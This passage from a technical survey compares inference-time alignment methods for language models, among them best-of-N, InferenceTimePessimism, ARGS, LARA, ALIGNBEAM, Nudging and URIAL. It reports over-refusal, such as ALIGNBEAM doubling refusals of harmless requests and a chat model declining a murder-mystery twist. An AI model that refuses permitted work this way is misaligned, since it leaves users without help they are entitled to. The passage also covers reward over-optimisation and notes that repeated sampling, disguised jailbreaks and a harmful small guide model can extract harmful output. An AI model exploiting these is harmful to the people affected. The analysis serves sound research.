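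In theory, best-of-N's regret has two parts. One shrinks roughly as C/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √(N · ε²), where ε is the reward model's typical error, because a larger sample also contains more answers that the reward model has overrated. Even at the best N, the guaranteed regret scales with ε^(2/3), where the ideal is ε. If ε falls tenfold, the ideal regret falls tenfold, but best-of-N's guaranteed regret falls only by a factor of about 4.6.

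So a frozen model can have a performance tax, because the selection step discards correct answers in favour of ones that score higher.

### Limiting the selection pressure

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of answers from the strength of selection. It draws N answers and scores them as before, then gives each one the weight

(score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ

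The developer sets the strength β, and the program picks the threshold λ so that the average weight is 1. The program then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Because the weight rises linearly with the score, an answer with an extreme score gets much less of a boost than under an exponential tilt. Drawing more answers improves the estimate of λ and makes the program more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make the selection stricter.

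In the invented example with β = 0.5, λ is 0 and the weights are 0, 2 and 4. With a large sample, the method returns B 60% of the time and C 40%. Its average true quality is 0.60, which is higher than the peak for best-of-N, and it stays there however large N gets. But the developer still has to choose β well, because at β = 0.1 the method always returns C and true quality is zero. The theoretically best β depends on the coverage coefficient and the reward-model error, and the developer usually doesn't know either.

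On GSM8K, accuracy under InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall as N grew. The next table shows how much each method improved the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, compared with a single answer. The reward models are listed from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
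| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With OASST, best-of-N used more than 8,000 times as much compute as a single answer and got worse results. With the two largest reward models, the difference between the methods is within the margin of error, so pessimism helps mostly when the reward model is weak. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the table shows it at its best β but shows best-of-N at its largest N. Sriraman and Block point out that in these experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the more complicated method or matched it with fewer samples.

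They also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when quality is measured by win rate against the frozen model and error by wrong choices between pairs. Best-of-N still over-optimises at large N in their setting, so they add a variant with a different penalty and prove that its win rate doesn't decline as N grows. Huang and colleagues themselves expect little difference between the methods on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, including all the tasks in their main experiments. The theoretical flaw in best-of-N may therefore matter less in practice than the choice of N.

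The choice of N can't rely on the scores, because they rise with N whether or not the answers improve. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true benefit of each N from a log that has one answer per request and its real outcome, such as whether a user was satisfied. For each logged answer, they sample fresh answers to estimate the share u that score lower, then weight the logged outcome by N · u^(N−1), with a correction that reduces noise. Their cautious rule picks the N whose improvement over a single answer has the highest lower confidence limit, and returns to N = 1 if no lower limit is above zero. When the log is large, this rule protects against harm with high probability. It also adds a development cost, because someone has to collect the outcomes and pay for the fresh samples.

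### Adapting to each request

The same selection strength can be too cautious for one request and too bold for another. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) set the strength according to the distribution of scores. When many answers score close to the maximum (a heavy tail), they recommend pessimism, because the top scores are then the least trustworthy. When high scores are rare (a light tail), they recommend bolder selection, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few excellent answers.

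Their method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses about the √N highest. For each of these, it takes the logarithm of how many times closer the score is to 1 than the next score below the group. κ is the average of these logarithms. The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. At α = 1, the weights are exponential in the score, and at α = 2 they are linear, as in InferenceTimePessimism.

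Suppose the calculation uses only two top scores, 0.98 and 0.96, and the next score is 0.92. Then κ is about 1.04, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.91, which is close to full pessimism. If the three scores are instead 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, κ is about 0.03 and α is 1.23.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers. Best-of-N eventually over-optimised, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without Best-of-N's later collapse. The pattern was similar on open-ended requests, but this is weaker evidence because another reward model's score stood in for true quality. The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers, so the method adds little reliability unless a service generates at least that many for each request, which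 takes a lot of computation at run time.

### Rejecting bad answers early

Best-of-N finishes every answer before it discards all but one. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that saves computation by rejecting unpromising steps before the output is complete. The paper deals mainly with diffusion models, which start from noise or a blank text and refine the whole output over many steps.

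A separately trained value model predicts the reward a partial output will lead to. At each step, the program proposes a next version and accepts it with a probability that depends on its predicted value minus a ceiling. Ordinary rejection sampling uses the highest possible reward as the ceiling, so it rejects almost everything when high rewards are rare. Madhow and colleagues instead learn a ceiling for each partial output, which predicted values exceed with only a small probability δ. A larger δ reduces the compute needed but makes the sampling less exact.

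The largest savings in computing they report are sevenfold compared with best-of-N and 12.5-fold compared with rejection sampling. Both come from a toy problem in which the "model" generates points on a plane and only about one point in a thousand earns a reward. On that problem, the method needed 5.5 times as much computing as a single unguided sample, while rejection sampling needed 69 times as much.

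On LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights, the savings were much smaller. The test used one fixed prompt for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A, B and C. The average reward was 0.77 out of 1 for a single unguided answer and 0.89 for best-of-2. The new method reached 0.89 with 1.21 times as many queries as a single answer, and 0.92 with 1.59 times as many, so it used 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-2.

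In another test, Madhow and colleagues trained the value model on 410 prompts, all variations on one polite refusal, and the method still beat best-of-N on 102 new prompts with the same amount of computation. They didn't test it on a standard model that writes one token after another, although the theory covers such models. Somebody must also generate training examples and train the value model first, so part of the computation saved at run time moves to development.

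### Training the choice back into the weights

A developer can do all of the sampling before deployment. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to spread the compute needed for search over future requests. In the simplest version, the developer runs best-of-N on a large set of prompts and trains the model to imitate the selected answers. The trained model then gives similar answers with a single sample.

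The process can also run in rounds, as in a method called BOND. Each round's model imitates the best-of-N answers of the previous round's model. If every round worked perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 would equal best-of-64 (4 × 4 × 4 = 64) but take only 12 draws per prompt. In practice, each round adds errors, and the result is just as vulnerable to an overrated answer as best-of-64.

Distilling best-of-N removes the extra computation at run time but may bring back a performance tax. Lin and colleagues used this method in the OpenLLaMA-3B experiment, where the model got worse at translation and reading comprehension.

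Developers can also train a model specifically for use with best-of-N. Standard training maximises the quality of one answer, but with best-of-N the user sees only the best of several, so a model with a few brilliant answers and some bad ones may serve better than a consistently decent one. Balashankar and colleagues adjust the training reward for this. They draw 100 answers to each training prompt and replace each score with its rank among them. Then they transform the rank u so that the highest-ranked answers count for more, using exp(10u) for best-of-4, and run ordinary reinforcement learning.

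With best-of-4 at run time, their models beat the best existing training methods in win rate by up to 3 percentage points on helpfulness and up to 8 on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so the 3-point gain is not very secure.

They also trained a model for the opposite situation, in which an attacker repeats a request and keeps the most harmful answer. Coverage helps the attacker here, because a model that fulfils a harmful request 1% of the time has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 299 tries. Training against the worst of N answers improved the win rate for harmlessness by up to 5 points.

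*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several conflicting rewards. Suppose some users want answers of about 50 tokens and others about 150. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on the average of the two rewards, it wrote medium-length answers that suited neither group. When they trained it for best-of-N, it wrote a mixture of short and long answers, from which a reward model could pick the right kind for each user.

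In a test of helpfulness against harmlessness, their model made a better trade-off than standard training when using best-of-4, but did no better without sampling at run time. Both approaches require the developer to train the model first and then generate several answers per request.

### When training once is cheaper

The choice between sampling and distilling depends largely on the number of requests. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which is about making AI agents cheaper to run, uses a simple formula for the break-even point:

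requests = one-time cost / saving per request

Assume, for illustration, that writing one answer takes 1 unit of compute and scoring it takes 0.2 units. Best-of-16 then uses 19.2 units per request, while a distilled model uses 1, a saving of 18.2.

To train the distilled model, the developer runs best-of-16 on 20,000 prompts, which takes 384,000 units. Training on an answer takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so three passes over the 20,000 selected answers take another 180,000. Dividing the total of 564,000 units by 18.2 gives a break-even point of about 31,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day would reach it in 45 minutes. If staff, failed runs and safety tests multiplied the total by 100, the service would still break even in about three days.

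With best-of-4, sampling takes 4.8 units per request, and the saving is 3.8 units. Preparing the training data also takes fewer units, but the break-even point rises to about 73,000 requests.

*HyperAlign* (2026) reports timings from image generation. Training a small network to adjust the image model took 8 GPU-hours, and handling 1,000 prompts brought the total to 8.83 hours. FreeDoM, which guides each image at run time without such training, took 66 hours for the same prompts. At those rates, the trained approach uses less total time after about 123 images. FreeDoM isn't best-of-N, so the number doesn't carry over to language models, but it shows that training can save time after relatively few requests when the alternative adds a lot of computing to each one.

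These calculations assume that the trained model is as good as the sampling it replaces, that it loses no other abilities, and that the developer trains only once. If a company serves 50 clients with different preferences, and each sends 10,000 requests before its requirements change, no client's model would reach the 31,000 requests needed to make up for the computing used to train it. Sampling would take less computing for that company, and it may be the only choice for anyone without access to the weights. For a large service with stable aims, the extra computing that best-of-16 needs is justified only if distillation would seriously damage the model's other abilities.

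## Guiding each token with a reward model

Reward-guided decoding scores a single answer as the model writes it, so users can watch the answer appear, which best-of-N doesn't allow. The method may also help where coverage is poor. Suppose a good answer depends on three word choices, and the frozen model gets each right one time in ten. It then writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely for best-of-N to be practical. A program that scores ten candidate words at every step could get all three right in a single attempt. But the scorer has to identify the right word before the rest of the answer is written, which is hard.

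### How ARGS chooses a token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe one of the simplest versions (the name stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search). For each new token, the program goes through four steps:

1. Take the k tokens with the highest probability under the frozen model.
2. Append each one to the text so far, and score the result with a reward model.
3. Add w times this reward to the token's log-probability.
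4. Append the token with the highest total to the answer, and start again.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants advice on job interviews and has already said which jobs they are applying for. Without guidance, the model asks again what kind of work they would like. With guidance, it suggests practising answers to likely questions. The first reply begins with "What" and the second with "Have", and some invented numbers illustrate how guidance could cause that change.

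| First word | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Total at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.39 |
| Have | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Sure | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.0 | −1.50 |

"Have" wins because it is both fairly likely and well rewarded. At w = 10, "Sure" would win, since the reward would then outweigh almost any difference in probability.

The main tests used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, after fine-tuning on conversations that people had rated as helpful and harmless. Guidance raised the average reward from 5.73 to 6.87, but these scores came from the same reward model that had guided the answers. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided answers as better or equal in 64% of comparisons with always taking the most likely token, and in 54% of comparisons with ordinary random sampling. Ties count in ARGS's favour, so the guided answers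 could have lost to random sampling more often than they won.

Stronger guidance helped only up to a certain w, above which the reward itself fell and the answers drifted away from the prompt. Even at the recommended setting, one guided answer about winter gloves has seven sentences in a row that begin with "They are also".

### The 2024 cost figures

ARGS needs one step of the main model and k scores for every token:

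time per token = time for the main model + k · time for the reward model

On OPT-2.7b, Khanov and colleagues found that guidance with k = 10 made generation take 1.9 times as long and raised the average reward by 6.8%. They call this a reasonable trade-off, but the 6.8% depends on where the reward scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. A reward model is trained only on the difference between the scores of paired answers, so adding 10 to every score would leave its preferences unchanged and make the percentage much smaller.

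The slowdown also depends on the size of the reward model. The OPT tests used reward models with 125 and 350 million weights, far smaller than the main model. In the LLaMA tests, the reward model was as large as the model it guided, so scoring ten candidates and running the main model once takes about 11 times as much arithmetic as generating a token without guidance. The delay would grow by a smaller factor if a graphics processor scored the candidates in parallel.

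These experiments provide little evidence about the performance tax. Khanov and colleagues measured reward, variety of wording, relevance to the prompt and GPT-4's preferences. They did not test knowledge, mathematics or coding, and they left multi-step reasoning for later work.

### Scoring an unfinished sentence

The words "I can't" might begin "I can't help with that" or "I can't recommend this film enough". The quality of such a fragment depends on how the language model is likely to finish it, and a reward model trained on complete answers was not trained to predict that.

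ARGS does not correct for this problem and applies an ordinary reward model to fragments. Chittepu and colleagues compare it with two methods that train a scorer for fragments. One of them, PARGS, truncates the preferred and rejected answers and trains a reward model on the fragments, assuming that the one from the preferred answer is better. This assumption can be wrong when the rejected answer's only mistake is in its last sentence, because PARGS then trains the scorer to give a good opening a lower score.

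The CD-Q version of Controlled Decoding trains a value function to predict the average reward of the finished answers that the frozen model would produce from a partial answer. If 70% of those finished answers earn a reward of 1 and the other 30% earn −2, the partial answer's value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1.

Even a perfect value function would not reproduce the tilted distribution, because it averages R where the exact rule averages exp(R/β). An opening that always leads to a reward of 0.5 has the same value as one that leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. But with β at 0.1, the exact rule gives the uncertain opening about 74 times the weight, since later choices can still favour the better ending.

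A practical difficulty is that each fragment in the training data usually has only one ending. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that measured calibration) found in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* that a scorer trained to predict the final reward at every token tended to give nearly the same value throughout an answer, which is little help in choosing between candidates. They instead required only that the average of the predictions over an answer match its reward. This rule doesn't guarantee that any single prediction is correct, so the support for it is experimental.

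They guided every token that Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, generated in response to 100 harmful and 100 everyday requests. A separate reward model scored the answers, and higher scores are better in both columns.

| Qwen3-1.7B guided by | Harmful requests | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| scorer trained to match the reward at every token | 12.99 | 3.13 |
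| scorer trained to match it on average | 16.25 | 5.53 |

ARGS made the model somewhat safer and much less helpful, while guidance with either value model improved both scores. The loss of helpfulness therefore came from a poor scorer and is not inevitable when intervening at every token. On Llama-3.2-1B, ARGS left helpfulness almost unchanged, and the value models again did better on both tests.

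### A comparison with trained models

In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues compared token-level guidance with best-of-N and with training. They fine-tuned two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example answers. The inference-time methods used these fine-tuned models with their weights frozen. They also trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people judged the two qualities separately.

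Their own method, LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), combines the two scores:

score = helpfulness − λ · harmfulness

The developer chooses a limit on average harmfulness, and a program finds the smallest λ that meets it. Raising λ never makes the tilted distribution more harmful on average, so a binary search works. The search used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Any sampling or guidance method can then use the combined score, although with token-level guidance λ is only a sensible estimate.

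The search also showed how safe the frozen Llama model could become. With no penalty, best-of-20 averaged a harm score of −3.50, where lower is safer. Meeting a limit of −4 required a λ of about 0.6, and meeting −4.5 required a λ of 17. No λ met a limit of −5, so poor coverage restricts safety as well as quality.

Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-20, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q with three trained models:

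- the plainly fine-tuned model, with no further alignment
- Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to raise helpfulness while keeping harmfulness under a limit
- SafeDPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers and takes their safety into account.

They ran each inference-time method with no penalty for harm, with the calibrated λ, and with a λ set deliberately too high. Two larger reward models then rated the answers to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

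In the Llama results, Safe-RLHF had the best trade-off. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ did best among the inference-time methods, with more helpful answers than SafeDPO and similar harmlessness. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q left the weights frozen, but their guidance still made the answers less helpful, as well as safer, than those of the plainly fine-tuned model.

The result has some weaknesses as evidence about token-level guidance. All three methods used w = 2 and 50 candidates, but the effect of w depends on the scale of a scorer's outputs, so the same value can mean mild guidance with one scorer and strong guidance with another. The team also had to write its own version of CD-Q. Many BeaverTails prompts invite harmful answers, so part of the lost helpfulness may be appropriate refusals. The Qwen comparison was smaller, with 256 prompts and without PARGS. Neither comparison tested mathematics,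 coding or factual knowledge.

### Why the judges disagreed

Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the same Llama answers from 1 to 10 for each quality. The ranking was broadly similar, with Safe-RLHF first and best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO. However, changing λ made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20, although it clearly changed the reward models' scores.

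This is partly because GPT-4o-mini hardly separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Across all methods and values of λ, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. It seems to have rated answers mostly on general quality. Since λ trades helpfulness against harmlessness, a judge that merges them will register little change as λ varies.

Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the reward models for measuring this trade-off. This is reasonable, but a low correlation shows only that the reward models separate the two qualities, not that they measure either one accurately. It also doesn't explain why CD-Q did much better with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The finding that holds when the judge changes is that ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness.

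### What guidance cost in that comparison

LARA needs two scorers, one for helpfulness and one for harm. If each is as large as the main model, scoring 50 candidates for a token takes 101 times as much computation as generating the token without guidance. Best-of-20 with the same scorers takes 60 times as much computation as a single answer, because the main model generates each of the 20 answers and both scorers evaluate it. Token-level guidance can therefore use more computation than best-of-20 and still give worse results.

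The team trained each CD-Q scorer to output a value for every possible next token in one pass, which removed most of this computation. By the same count, a guided token then takes three times as much arithmetic as an unguided one.

The development tax is smaller than for Safe-RLHF but far from zero. LARA skips the last stage of training, in which reinforcement learning changes the main model, but it still needs a fine-tuned starting model, human judgements of thousands of answers, and two trained scorers. PARGS and CD-Q also need scorers trained on fragments.

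### Guidance from a second language model

A small model that has already had alignment training can take the place of a reward model. Proxy tuning uses two small models, one aligned and one base, to adjust a large base model. It gives each token v a new probability proportional to

p_large(v) · p_small aligned(v) / p_small base(v)

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The small base model gives them even odds, and its aligned version gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.24 and 0.64, so the second token's probability rises from 40% to about 73%. Taking logarithms turns this into the ARGS rule with w = 1, where the reward is the log of the ratio between the small models. (A related method, ROSE, contrasts one model's probabilities under different prompts.)

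Proxy tuning requires all three models to divide text into the same tokens, which usually means that they come from the same family. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) removed this restriction in ALIGNBEAM. They designed it for models that companies have fine-tuned for a subject such as medicine or finance, since such training often weakens refusals. A small instruct model, the anchor, guides the start of the answer:

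1. The program takes the anchor's 50 likeliest next tokens, converts them to text, and looks up the matching tokens in the main model's vocabulary. With models from different families, about 12% have no single match, and the default version drops them.
2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each remaining token, and keeps the best three as openings.
3. It extends each opening to six tokens in the same way.
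4. The main model completes all three answers alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Only a few tokens need guidance because a model's decision to refuse usually shows in its first words. In a test with stronger mixing, guiding just three tokens raised refusals of plain harmful requests to 93%.

The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, refused with and without ALIGNBEAM. Chawla and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of about 22 set phrases.

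| Requests | Alone | With ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 17.5% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| WildJailbreak (disguised harmful requests) | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| JBB-Benign (harmless requests) | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | 11.0% | 22.3% |

Over-refusal roughly doubled. The anchor causes much of it, because the main model inherits the anchor's tendency to refuse doubtful requests. Most disguised requests got through, since the harmful part of the answer can come after the guided opening. Adding ALIGNBEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests well, lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 62% to 52%.

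Chawla and colleagues report that accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on school mathematics and on medical questions. They measured this with a single opening, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the anchor. The safety results come from a different mode, with three openings, so they do not report both sets of results for any one configuration. The medical result is also uninformative because the model scored 13.1% even without guidance, which is worse than guessing on a test with four or five options.

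### The time ALIGNBEAM takes

Chawla and colleagues compared the time per request with that of the same model without any added method.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| ALIGNBEAM with one opening | about 2× |
| Fixed refusal sentence at the start | 2.4–3.2× |
| Llama Guard filter on answers | 3.9–5.5× |
| Llama Guard filter on requests | 4.1–6.0× |
| ALIGNBEAM with three openings | 4.6–6.6× |
| Proxy tuning | 4.9–5.4× |

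On Llama-3.1-8B, the average request took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. Most of that time went to completing three answers rather than guiding tokens. The version that uses less compute writes one answer and guides only its first three tokens. It keeps about 80% of the safety gain, but it has no judge. In a separate test, removing the judge left refusals of harmful requests about the same or slightly higher. It also raised refusals on XSTest, which includes many harmless questions, from 40.0% to 46.4%.

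The rival methods look slower in the table than they need to be, because Chawla and colleagues ran the filters and proxy tuning in the same three-answer setup. With a main model of 8 billion weights and two helpers of 3 billion each, proxy tuning takes (8 + 3 + 3)/8 = 1.75 times the arithmetic of the main model alone. Generating three answers raises that to 5.25 times, which agrees with the measured slowdown. A service that generated only one answer would need much less computation.

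### Handing over only when the model is unsure

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, reduce the overhead by leaving most tokens unchanged. They found that base models and their aligned versions differ mainly where the base model's most likely token has a low probability. For Llama-2-70b on school mathematics, when that probability was below 10%, the aligned model ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time.

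In Nudging, a large base model generates text until the probability of its most likely token drops below a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then adds one word, and the large model continues. The small model mostly inserts phrases such as "Sure" or "Let's" and markers such as the "1." of a numbered list. These set up a helpful, step-by-step answer, and the large model supplies most of the content.

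Here are average scores over 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70b and 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27b and 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7b and 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On average, Nudging scores close to the large aligned model in every family, so it may avoid much of the computation that training requires. Fei and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning stage alone took 11,776 GPU-hours for one model with 405 billion weights. But results on individual tasks can differ widely. Gemma with Nudging scored 50 on questions about dates, where the aligned Gemma scored 70, and 43 on puzzles about coin flips, where the aligned model scored 11.

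Nudging also works across model families, although the choice of baseline makes the result look better. Gemma-2-27b, nudged by the 7b Llama chat model, scored 65.3 on school mathematics. Fei and colleagues compare this with 48.5 for the large Llama chat model, but Gemma-2-27b's own aligned version scored 85.4. A developer with a new base model and an old small helper gets usable answers quickly, but in this case scores 20 points lower than with the aligned version.

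### How much faster is Nudging?

Fei and colleagues timed Nudging, proxy tuning and ensembling on 100 mathematics problems with Gemma 2 models. Ensembling averages the probabilities of the large and small models at each token.

| | Ensembling | Proxy tuning | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 3,026 s | 5,330 s | 286 s |
| Calls to the large model per 100 tokens | 100 | 100 | about 10 |
| Token probabilities needed at each step | 5 | 100 | 1 |

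Nudging ran almost 19 times as fast as proxy tuning, mostly because of the test setup. All three methods used an interface that reread the whole text on every call, which greatly slows methods that call the model for every token. If the models store their intermediate results, proxy tuning with a 27b model and two 2b models needs (27 + 2 + 2)/27 ≈ 1.15 times the arithmetic of the 27b model alone. Nudging with stored results ran Llama-2-70b at 0.87 times its normal speed, so answers took about 15% longer. With stored results, the two methods may therefore slow generation by similar amounts.

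Nudging's clearer advantage is that it needs less access to the large model. Fei and colleagues say that most commercial interfaces return at most the five likeliest tokens with their probabilities, which is too few for proxy tuning or for ARGS with 10 or 50 candidates. Nudging needs only one probability, though it can't work with a service that returns only finished text. Using nudging through an interface also wastes tokens, because the large model writes 16 at a time and the program discards everything after the first uncertain one. Depending on the model family, this discarded 47–76% of the large model's tokens, so users would pay for about two to four tokens for each one they kept.

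Whether the guidance makes the large model's behavior better or worse depends on the small model. Fei and colleagues point out that someone could use a small model trained to be harmful to guide a large base model in the same way.

### Steering a fraction of the tokens

Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to guidance by a value model. Their method, Sparse Junction Steering, measures the frozen model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

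H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

The entropy is zero when the model is certain and about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the value model scores the likeliest candidates and shifts their probabilities. Otherwise, the frozen model continues without guidance. A threshold of about 1 worked best across the models and tasks tested.

Guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens worked best. Guiding more than that did not improve answers further and sometimes made them worse, probably because the value model's errors then affect choices that the frozen model would have made well. With guidance on 20–40% of tokens, Qwen3 base models matched their instruct versions on most of the tests. Llama 3 base models matched theirs on safety but not on helpfulness or truthfulness, a gap that Hu and colleagues attribute to less fluent writing.

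If the value model is as large as the main model and scores ten candidates per guided token, guiding every token takes about 11 times the usual arithmetic. Guiding a fifth of the tokens takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 times the usual arithmetic, plus up to 0.8 for the value model to read the tokens it skipped. In most of their experiments, Hu and colleagues matched best-of-8 by guiding about this share of tokens, with about a quarter of the computation.

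The evidence for quality is weaker than the evidence for savings. The reward model that scored the answers and the one that supplied the value model's training signal both come from the Skywork series, so they may share errors. A check with GPT-4o showed similar trends. The main tests cover harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, but not mathematics or coding.

Sparse guidance still requires training a value model and holding it in memory beside the main one. It saves less computation on harmful requests, because models are less certain there and more tokens cross the entropy threshold. Computing the entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which in practice means running the model oneself.

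Nudging and Sparse Junction Steering also depend on the frozen model being uncertain when it is about to produce a false statement or a harmful step. If it is confident, neither method intervenes. Instruct models are often overconfident, so a threshold that works on a base model may miss more errors on an instruct model.

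## Aligning a base model with examples in the prompt

Nudging needs a second, aligned model to supply a few words of each answer, but a prompt can do a similar job with the base model alone. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same text, called URIAL, before every request. It contains a short instruction and three worked examples. The method needs no reward model and no training.

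### The URIAL prompt

The instruction introduces a list of conversations with a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that may refuse controversial requests. In the first example, someone asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests going to the authorities. In the second, it explains how a detective can lawfully get a suspect to confess, and in the third, it lists types of renewable energy. The user's request comes last, in the same format, and the base model continues the document by writing the next answer.

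Lin and colleagues wrote the examples in ChatGPT's style, with a greeting, a numbered list where suitable, and a friendly closing line. This style made a large difference. On their own test, which scores answers from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with only a template marking the question and answer. Plainly written examples raised the average to 3.18, and examples chosen for each request from a pool of 800,000 raised it to 3.72. URIAL, which uses the ChatGPT-style examples, raised it to 4.33.

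### How few tokens alignment training changes

URIAL grew out of a comparison between base models and their aligned versions. Lin and colleagues had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token.

For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry". In an answer about chihuahuas, the base model would have chosen most of the same factual words, including the name of the breed. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea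 that a model acquires its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment training mostly teaches it a style.

The percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. The base model always continued the aligned model's text, so it was never tested on continuing from a bad start of its own. In a 280-token answer, 7.8% is about 22 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and one of them may determine whether it fulfils a harmful request.

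Later work suggests that the hypothesis fits some abilities and kinds of training better than others. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a small added component holding only the "superficial" part of alignment restored 88% of the safety alignment that a model had lost, without lowering its score on a general knowledge test. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than chat style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on reasoning and mathematics problems and found that reinforcement learning changed far fewer of the base model's choices than training on example answers did.

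### URIAL's scores and their judges

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful ones for safety. The table shows the average of the six scores.

| Base model | With URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|
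| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |

On a sample of 100 requests, human judges also preferred Mistral with URIAL more often than the official version (20.0% of cases against 8.9%), and called the rest ties.

Nearly half of Mistral's lead comes from depth and engagement, which the examples were written to encourage. Its answers with URIAL were also 20% longer than the official chat model's, and language models used as judges tend to score longer answers higher. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama-2-70b beat its chat version with answers a third shorter. The choice of Mistral chat model is a more serious weakness, because it was an early one, trained only to imitate example answers, and Mistral soon replaced it with a much better version.

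### The evidence for forgetting and excessive refusal

Lin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes models forget facts and refuse harmless requests, but their evidence is mainly individual cases. Mistral's chat version answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the correct new name, Meta. Llama-2-70b's chat version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while the base model with URIAL listed ten.

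The URIAL paper does not count how often either failure occurs. Its factuality scores give mixed support: URIAL led by 0.21 points on Mistral-7b and 0.11 on Llama-2-70b but trailed by 0.10 on Llama-2-7b. The paper also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning Llama-13b on a set of machine-written instructions cut its general knowledge score from 42.5 to 30.3. This shows that fine-tuning can do serious damage, as other studies have found, but not that it damaged the official chat versions.

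### A wider test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models with their instruct versions on MT-Bench. This test has 80 conversations, each with a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. Here are six of the pairs.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: instruct | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: instruct |
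|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
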